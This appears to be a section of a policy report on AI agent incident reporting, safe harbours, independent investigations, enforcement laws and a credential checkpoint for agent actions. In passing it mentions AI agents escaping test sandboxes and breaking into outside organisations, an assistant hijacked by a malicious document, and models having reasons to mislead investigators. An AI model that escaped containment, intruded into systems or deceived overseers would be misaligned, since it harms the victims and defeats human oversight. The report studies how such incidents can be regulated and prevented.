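Victims also need a way to report incidents. In a European Commission poll, consumers who had problems with a product reported them to the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, to the manufacturer 26% and to a government agency only 10%. The linen mill would likewise call the hotel chain first. A regulator that relied on victims to contact it directly would miss most complaints, so operators should have to include in their reports any complaints they received about the same event.

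### GovAI's recommendations

GovAI's policy brief of September 2026, by Zaheed Kara, makes seven recommendations on reporting by frontier AI developers:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions.
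5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
6. Pilot safe harbours to encourage candid, early reports.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

The second recommendation would close the most important gap for the 2026 incidents, since most of them happened during companies' own tests or training. The fourth and fifth support the reports with evidence. The seventh addresses the weakness that inspectors found in hospitals, which recorded many events but did little about them.

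Near misses are harder for a reporting system to handle. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, so such events could easily make up most of a mandatory system's work. Wei and Heim find agreement in the literature that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss. GovAI's first recommendation is reasonable for a handful of large developers, at least if it covers only failures of a planned safeguard.

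Safe harbours and independent investigations are the most contentious of the seven. Safe harbours make reporting less risky for a company, and investigations give it less control over what the public learns.

### Safe harbours

Companies hesitate to report, Hoefer explains, because a candid report is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. It may state what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if the law kept their reports out of legal discovery, the process by which each side in a lawsuit obtains the other's documents. People do not always act as they say they will in surveys, but the pilots' record makes this answer believable.

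A Trump administration memo dated 7 December 2026 tells US agencies to spend 12 months encouraging companies to share cyber threat information they have no legal duty to disclose. Stan (2026), in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat sharing*, reports that agencies are to propose ways to reduce the liability that reporting can bring. Companies would still have to fix the weaknesses they report. In November, the White House's AI task force discussed a similar idea for banks, energy firms and other critical infrastructure providers, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*.

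Others in Washington are wary of legal protection for AI companies. Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*, quotes the US Treasury secretary telling AI companies, "We cannot absolve you of responsibility". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats liability for severe harms, with "no blanket safe harbor", as the backstop for pre-release testing. Both positions are compatible with a narrow protection for reports, but not a broad one.

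A broad safe harbour could protect negligent operators. In an earlier example, a payment limit cost the hotel chain $500 a year and prevented a 1% annual chance of a $200,000 mistake, an expected loss of $2,000 a year. Suppose that reporting the mistake reduced what the chain owed its victim to $50,000. Its expected loss without the limit would fall to $500 a year, the same as the cost of the limit, so it would have no financial reason to set the limit, even though it could prevent the mistake.

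One reply is to limit the safe harbour to fines, so that operators who report still owe compensation. This is sensible, but it gives up much of the benefit and works well only alongside good detection. Suppose the $2 million cost of reporting consists of $1.2 million in compensation, $0.6 million in fines and $0.2 million in other costs. Waiving only the fines reduces it to $1.4 million. If operators who conceal an incident still bear the full $2 million when caught, an additional penalty of at least $12 million is needed to make concealment as expensive as reporting on average when the chance of discovery is 10%, compared with $3 million under the broader safe harbour. With a 50% chance of discovery, $0.8 million is enough.

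The second objection is that victims could lose evidence. If a court could not see the hotel chain's report, the linen mill might never learn that the chain had set no payment limit. A company could even put its most damaging documents into a report to keep them out of court.

The best rule would protect the report but not the facts behind it. The mill could not use the chain's written admission against it, but could still obtain the log, the contract and the emails, and question the employee. Attorney-client privilege in American law works in much the same way, since a client cannot hide a fact by telling it to a lawyer. The mill would lose the chain's own explanation of its mistake, which might have saved months of work, but it would still have what it needed to prove its case if the chain had been required to keep a full log.

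This answer works less well for someone like Shambaugh, who cannot afford an expert to interpret 59 hours of an agent's activity. Victims should therefore receive a plain account of what the agent did to them and be free to use it however they choose. The protected part of the report could cover the company's analysis of why its safeguards failed, which the regulator needs more than the victim does.

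A safe harbour also needs conditions, or companies could wait until a journalist called and then claim its protection. It should cover only incidents that a company reports on time and before anyone else exposes them, and it should exclude deliberate harm, false statements and repeated failures that the company had promised to fix. Google would not have qualified for the Gemini intrusions, because it disclosed them only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked. OpenAI would not have qualified for the Medicare portal either, because it waited at least 29 days. Anthropic reported the visa applications itself, but it took more than a week, so its protection would have depended on the deadline.

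Legal protection for reports must also be clear. A 2005 US law created patient safety organisations, to which hospitals can send confidential information about harm. HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) found that the programme had fallen short nationally, partly because some hospitals still doubted its legal protections and were reluctant to share information. It also found that the programme had not meaningfully involved patients and families.

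The federal position on cybersecurity is also confusing. Stan writes that Congress let the liability protections in a 2015 law on sharing threat information lapse in January, but Constantin wrote in November that the law would expire in December. An agency can promise not to use a report in its own enforcement, but stopping a victim from suing would generally require legislation. A company's lawyer could reasonably advise waiting until the rules are settled.

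IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme, which could be much narrower than protection from liability for the incident itself. For a voluntary scheme, it also proposes a kind of bond that developers would pay in advance and get back in stages as long as they took part in good faith. Losing the bond would work like the penalty p without the regulator having to collect a fine afterwards, though someone would still have to discover the concealment.

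GovAI's proposal for a pilot is therefore good. For two years, a regulator could waive its own fines for companies that report incidents promptly, without changing the rules on compensation or underlying evidence. It could check a sample of logs before and during the trial to see whether companies reported a larger share of incidents. If they did not, the regulator could end the scheme having given up little.

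### Independent investigations

A company investigating its own failure has the best access to the evidence but also the strongest reasons to interpret it favorably. GovAI observes that the inquiries into incidents such as the Hugging Face breach were voluntary and limited. They produced concrete lessons but left important questions open. EU rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

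Wijk and colleagues' inquiry into the breach shows how much outside investigators can add. They established the agents' motive, which suggests a fix quite different from patching a server. But they were there at OpenAI's invitation and worked within its limits. An investigator with a legal right of access could choose what to examine without worrying about being invited back.

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes an independent agency to investigate AI incidents. The obvious model is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air crashes. Wei and Heim credit its collaborative reputation partly to its lack of regulatory authority and partly to its practice of letting outside experts and interested parties join an investigation. Airlines and manufacturers want to take part because they gain access to what the investigators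 learn.

US law also keeps the NTSB's conclusions about the cause of an accident out of lawsuits for damages, though plaintiffs can use its investigators' factual findings. A similar rule would suit AI agents. The linen mill could use an official timeline of the order in court but would have to make its own case that the hotel chain was careless.

AI companies can fairly object that investigators would see trade secrets and unpatched security weaknesses. The agency could publish those parts later or leave them out, as long as the agency, not the company, decided what to withhold. A harder problem is that few people can investigate a swarm of agents, and many of those who can either work or used to work for AI companies, or depend on them for access to models. Matias and Zhang call for strong standards on documenting and minimising conflicts of interest. The agency could also let company engineers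 explain their systems without giving them a say in the findings.

Agents' own accounts of an incident may be unreliable. Matias and Zhang warn that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, gives models an incentive to mislead investigators, and that no reliable method exists to minimise this. This is another reason for investigators to start with records the agents could not alter.

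Cost is a reason to investigate selectively. If each investigation took five people three months, 20 investigations a year would require 25 full-time investigators. A national government could afford that, but 20 investigations would cover only a small fraction of the hundreds or thousands of sandbox escapes that some researchers suspect. The agency could investigate every case in which an agent broke into another organisation or caused serious injury, plus a few near misses that keep recurring.

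A full investigation of one wrong payment by the plumbing firm's agent would cost far more than the mistake. But if 200 such firms reported the same kind of wrong payment, the agency could investigate the vendor they all used. It should then check six months later whether the vendor had fixed the fault.

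## How the requirements could be enforced

If a vendor still hasn't fixed a fault after six months, the agency needs a way to make it do so. Regulators usually act after a violation, when they learn of it from a report, a whistleblower or a victim, gather evidence, and seek a fine or a court order. Software could instead enforce a rule at the moment an agent acts, for example by refusing a payment from an agent with no named operator. This needs no investigator, but it works only for actions the agent can't take without the software's approval.

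### Fines and orders after the event

Under California's SB 53, only the state's attorney general can sue a large frontier developer that fails to report a critical safety incident, misleads the public about catastrophic risk or breaks its own published safety framework. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation. The law lets members of the public report incidents and protects employees who report serious dangers. It doesn't require an outside audit, so the state depends heavily on what the company and its staff choose to tell it.

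New York's attorney general will be able to seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation of the RAISE Act and up to $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers covered by the act.

These maximums are low for companies of this size. If a company has a one in ten chance of being caught hiding an incident, a $1 million penalty gives it a financial reason to report only when reporting would cost about $111,000 or less. The legal bills from a serious incident would probably exceed that.

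The European Commission, through its AI Office, has much stronger powers over general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order the developer to restrict the model or take it off the market. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of €40 billion, that is €1.2 billion.

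| Law | Who can act | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
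| FRONTIER Act | US attorney general, and state attorneys general who opt in | $1 million per violation per day for most duties | Bill in Congress |

All four are aimed at developers, but the EU's rules for high-risk systems also cover operators. National authorities will do most of the enforcement. The maximum fine for breaking an operator's duties is again €15 million or 3% of turnover, but a small firm faces the lower of the two. A recruitment agency with a turnover of €2 million that failed to keep its screening agent's logs would risk at most €60,000. This scales the penalty sensibly for small operators, although it will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

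### The European and American inquiries

The AI Office has begun to use its powers in response to the break-ins of summer 2026. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said that the office had sent requests for information about security, outside evaluation and model monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) explains that the requests went to OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in and to Anthropic about a model that got into three outside organisations. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the office judged them insufficient.

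News reports, including Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, called this an investigation, but the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open them against both companies, possibly that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. As of 6 December, the EU had no formal case against either company and had fined neither.

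The Commission's main difficulty is the AI Act's exemption for research, because both companies were testing their models at the time. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Legal experts doubt that the Act covers such failures. If they are right, the largest fines in the table might not apply to internal research, where most of the year's known incidents began.

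The duty to report is also hard to enforce while its limits are unclear. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirms that OpenAI filed no formal report on the "RubyGems" incident. The AI Office knew about it anyway and was in contact with the company. But the Act is unclear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it, so OpenAI may not have broken the rule.

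The US Federal Trade Commission is relying on its much older authority over unfair and deceptive business practices. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, and it reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

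The agency can use this power without an AI law, but it covers agent incidents only partly. If a company told customers that its test agents could not reach the internet when its staff knew otherwise, the statement could be deceptive, but the escape itself might not break any consumer rule. The agency also generally cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind. It seeks an order first, and the company faces fines if it breaks that order. This process is slow, but the orders often last 20 years and can require regular outside assessments.

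### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create federal powers designed for AI. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July with co-sponsors from both parties. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was referred to two House committees that day. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

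The bill uses the same computing threshold for frontier models as the state laws but has a much wider definition of a critical safety incident. Loss of control of a model counts even if nobody is hurt, and so does any unauthorised access to its weights. A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident after learning enough to reasonably believe that it had occurred. The Hugging Face breach would very likely have qualified. People would disagree about whether smaller escapes qualified, because the bill does not define loss of control.

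Each day of a continuing violation counts separately, so the maximum fine grows with each day of delay. OpenAI knew about the Medicare intrusion for at least 29 days before it told Australia. If it had taken that long to tell the US government under this bill, its report would have been at least 26 days late and the maximum fine about $26 million, assuming the intrusion counted as loss of control. Developers would send their reports in confidence to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and to state attorneys general who opted in. The reporting section does not require developers to tell the victim, which is a serious omission.

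The bill also has something like an operator of record, but only for large developers, so the hotel chain would not have to file anything. Large developers would have to file their owners' names and three contacts, renew the filing every year, and stop developing or running frontier models if it lapsed. False information would carry a penalty of $10,000 a day.

In the most serious cases, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model, even one that its developer used only internally. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office states that a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made a new finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The penalty for violating an order could reach $10 million a day.

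Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the sponsors want uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules. The bill would therefore bar states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. The summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as its targets. States could still regulate the people and companies that deploy and use AI, and set rules for their own purchases.

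Under that exception, a state could still require the hotel chain to name itself as the operator, keep a log and report a bad payment. It would have more trouble imposing logging duties on the firm that trained the model. A separate Senate draft may leave states less room. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would override state AI laws while creating a duty of care for AI firms.

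### Refusing the action

In *Response to Consultation*, Erik P proposes enforcing the requirements at the moment an agent acts, under the rule "no credential, no action". A checkpoint between agents and their tools would allow a high-impact action only if the agent can show who is responsible for it and what it is authorized to do. The document is an individual's submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system, and attaches a fuller design sent to the US standards institute NIST in January 2026.

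Erik P compares this to a cash machine. Someone with a Citibank card can withdraw $200 from a Bank of America machine on a Saturday because software verifies the card, the account and the relationship between the banks during the withdrawal. The banks use the record to settle up on Monday. He objects that most controls on agents operate before the action, as testing does, or after it, as liability does.

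Suppose the hotel chain allows its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on linen, and the agent tries to pay $230,400 for the mistaken towel order. The payment service runs the checkpoint.

1. The agent sends its payment request and credential. The checkpoint holds the request before any money moves.
2. The checkpoint verifies the signature, looks the agent up in a registry and confirms that nobody has revoked the credential.
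3. It reads the names of the responsible parties and finds the hotel chain listed as operator. An agent with no operator gets no further.
4. It compares a fingerprint of the agent's current setup with the fingerprint on the credential. The fingerprint is a hash covering the model, scaffolding, tools and settings, so an agent that someone has modified since its approval fails.
5. It confirms that the credential belongs to this agent and fits this request, which stops a thief from reusing an old approval.
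6. It compares the amount with the permission, refuses the payment and writes a signed "denial receipt" giving the reason.

An employee reads the reason and corrects the order to 4,800 towels, and the agent requests a payment of $19,200. This time the checkpoint issues a short-lived token that is valid only for this payment. The payment service checks the token and pays. The checkpoint then adds a receipt to a hash chain.

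The order of the last two steps leaves a small gap, because the payment would have no receipt if the checkpoint's storage failed just after it. A rule that lets an agent act only when logging works should require the checkpoint to record the request before issuing a token, and to refuse the token if it cannot record the request.

When the checkpoint cannot verify a credential, for example because the registry is offline, its response would depend on the type of action. It would block payments and other irreversible actions, since a refused payment is easy to retry. Cutting power to a moving robot can be dangerous, so the checkpoint would disable a machine's dangerous movements but keep its sensors and communications running. For minor actions that can be undone, it could rely for a while on an earlier approval.

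The checkpoint is much better at enforcing limits than at recognising mistakes. In the original towel example, the chain had set no spending limit, so its permission would have covered the $230,400 payment. The payment would have gone through unless the payment service itself required a person to confirm payments above a threshold. Erik P's design allows for such thresholds. In his example, an assistant hijacked by a malicious document attempts a wire transfer, which fails because nobody has confirmed it. A hidden instruction to send $9,000 to a stranger would still succeed if the threshold were $10,000 and the permission did not limit who could receive money.

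The setup fingerprint is the least practical part. If a vendor updated its software every week, the hotel chain would have to renew its approval 52 times a year and would soon start doing so automatically. It would be better to require new approval only for new tools or wider permissions and let the vendor certify routine updates. The agent's own software also supplies the fingerprint, so it could be written to send an old one unless the checkpoint had independent proof of the current setup.

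The submission reports no trial of the design. It also acknowledges that no standards body governs two things the checkpoint should verify: whether consent is still current and who has accepted liability for the action. Its author has applied for patents on consent management and on accountability for autonomous systems, so he might profit if regulators adopted something similar. The design's individual parts are fairly ordinary, though, and a regulator could test them on payments without accepting the whole plan.

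The amount of work needed to run the checkpoint depends mainly on how often a person has to step in. If the hotel chain made 30 payments a month above the threshold and each took five minutes to check, checking them would take two and a half hours. False refusals would add to this, since the checkpoint would wrongly hold up about one payment in 83 at the rate Nian and colleagues reported for Aegis.

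### Who would run the checkpoint

The payment service in the example is a good choice to run the checkpoint because it already checks payments and has no stake in which mill gets the order. The hotel chain's vendor would be a worse choice because it could approve its own agents too readily to keep customers happy. The submission says that one provider could run all the parts, or separate organisations could run the registry, the credentials, the checkpoint and the receipts.

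A large online marketplace would be the most worrying choice to run the checkpoint. It may sell its own shopping agent, and Amazon has already gone to court to keep Perplexity's rival agent off its site. A marketplace that controlled the checkpoint could use security as a pretext to turn competitors away, or charge them for approval. It would also see what every competing agent was trying to buy. Erik P similarly warns against closed control of consent and liability checks, and wants both to be open infrastructure.

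The law could require a platform to accept a valid credential from any approved issuer, and to refuse an agent only for published reasons. Denial receipts would make these rules easier to enforce. If a marketplace refused 2% of requests from its own agent and 9% of those from rivals' agents with equivalent credentials, a competition authority would know where to start investigating. Refused agents should get signed copies of the receipts, so that the authority doesn't have to rely on the marketplace for them.

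Having several issuers and checkpoints also limits the damage when one fails. The rule that blocks payments during an outage is safe for one shop, but if a single company verified every agent in a country, a fault there on payday could stop wages across thousands of businesses. With several issuers, however, the least strict may approve anyone who pays, so a regulator would have to inspect issuers and remove the bad ones.

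### Auditors, insurers and public buyers

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Reuters reports, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), that minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work before anyone has settled which internal controls a company must have. The commitment also doesn't cover ordinary operators.

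The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to have an outside auditor check each year whether they had followed their own safety frameworks. Such an audit can miss flaws in the framework itself. For example, OpenAI's on-call staff let the ExploitGym run continue after the alert on 27 June. If company procedure allowed this, the audit might have found nothing wrong. The Act would therefore also require the largest developers to have a government-licensed verifier judge, at least every six months, whether their frameworks were good enough.

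In both cases the company would hire and pay the auditor. The bill forbids an annual auditor and its client from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars payment that depends on the result. But an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. Licensed verifiers would also be immune from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed. Few firms might take the job without immunity, but immunity also removes one of the main reasons for an auditor to be careful. The threat of losing the licence partly replaces that incentive. The government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved proved unsafe, unless the verifier had caught the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

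Auditing an operator is simpler because an auditor can test the checkpoint by attacking it. Erik P's submission lists suitable attacks, such as replaying an old request, using a stolen token, changing the agent's configuration and asking for a tool outside its permissions. The checkpoint should refuse every time. The plumbing firm's vendor could pay for one such audit and share the result with all its customers.

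Insurers could enforce the same requirements through prices. Given the hotel chain's 1% annual chance of a $200,000 mistake, an insurer would expect to pay $1,000 a year if victims claimed successfully half the time. If the chain spent $500 on a payment limit that prevented the mistake, the insurer could cut the premium by $800 and both would save money. Insurers could also require a named operator and a log before paying out. Erik P points out that insurers in aviation, car-making and industry already require documented controls and a way to attribute accidents.

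Insurers would struggle to set premiums at first because there is little data on how often agents fail, which is another argument for incident reporting. They are also wary of losses that hit many customers at once. If one model update led the agents of 5,000 insured firms to overpay by $40,000 each in the same week, the claims would total $200 million. Insurers would probably respond with low caps or exclusions, leaving many victims without full compensation. Insurance would therefore help with routine mistakes but would be a poor substitute for regulating catastrophic ones.

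Governments can enforce the requirements through their purchasing contracts, without new legislation. A city that buys an agent to schedule building inspections could require a named operator, access to the log and notice of incidents within 24 hours, and could end the contract if the vendor failed to provide them. Vendors might then offer the same features to hotels and plumbers, since maintaining two versions costs money. This has no effect on anyone who never sells to a government, and officials may ignore a breach when replacing the system would be inconvenient. But it would be the quickest way to find out whether the requirements work in practice.

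### Operators who cannot be found or reached

A common objection to these requirements is that they would constrain only people who obey them. A fraudster would not register, keep an honest log or report an incident, so the burden would fall on law-abiding operators, such as a hotel chain, while the fraudster carried on as before.

Most of the agents in the known incidents of 2026 belonged to companies with registered offices and a lot to lose, so rules that only law-abiding operators follow would still cover a large part of the problem. The rules could reach other operators through the services they depend on, since even a fraudster's agent needs services such as a bank, a hosting company or a marketplace. These services can refuse an agent that has no credential, and the law can penalise services that don't check for one. Governments already use banks this way against money laundering.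 The approach works only if most services take part, because otherwise fraudsters will move to those that do not.

Checking an agent's credentials before releasing payment helps most with operators abroad. Suppose someone in a country that ignores American judgments runs an agent that sells hotels in Ohio towels that don't exist. An Ohio court could order compensation, but the hotels might never collect it. Their payment service could instead hold the money until the agent showed a credential backed by a bond or a local representative. The EU already requires developers based outside it to appoint a representative in the EU before selling a general-purpose model there.

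A shell company is a different problem because it can meet every formal requirement. Its owner could put $100 into the company, register 50 agents, abandon it after the first lawsuit and start another the next day. The FRONTIER Act would make private developers disclose anyone who owns 5% or more, and a register of operators could require the same. The registrar could then reject a new company whose owner had walked away from unpaid claims. A deposit that rose with the agents' spending power would still apply to owners who avoided this check by registering companies in relatives' names.

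False names are harder to stop. An operator could use a stolen passport or pay a student $200 to sign the forms. The registry could reject some false registrations by asking for a bank account in the same name and a live demonstration that the named person can pause the agent. The student would remain liable for what the agent did, which should deter anyone who understood that risk. These measures wouldn't stop every false registration, but each check makes it more expensive to run hundreds of disposable agents.

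A checkpoint at the bank also covers models that people download and run privately, because the bank checks the credential regardless of the model. The checkpoint can't detect an agent that deletes files on its operator's own computer, and it would not have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they were not making payments.

An agent that works through its operator's own browser can still pass for a person. Making everyone prove that they are human would force honest users to give up a good deal of privacy. For large payments, it is simpler to ask the account holder to confirm on a second device, whoever seems to be making the payment. Public posts have no such natural checkpoint. GitHub could have required a credential from the agent MJ Rathbun, but its operator could have logged in as an ordinary user and let the agent type.

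Some victims will therefore never learn who harmed them. British motor insurers jointly fund a body that compensates people injured by untraced hit-and-run drivers. A small levy on agent vendors or their insurers could fund similar compensation for financial losses. This would have paid the hotels in Ohio, though it would not have helped Shambaugh find out who was responsible for the attack on him.
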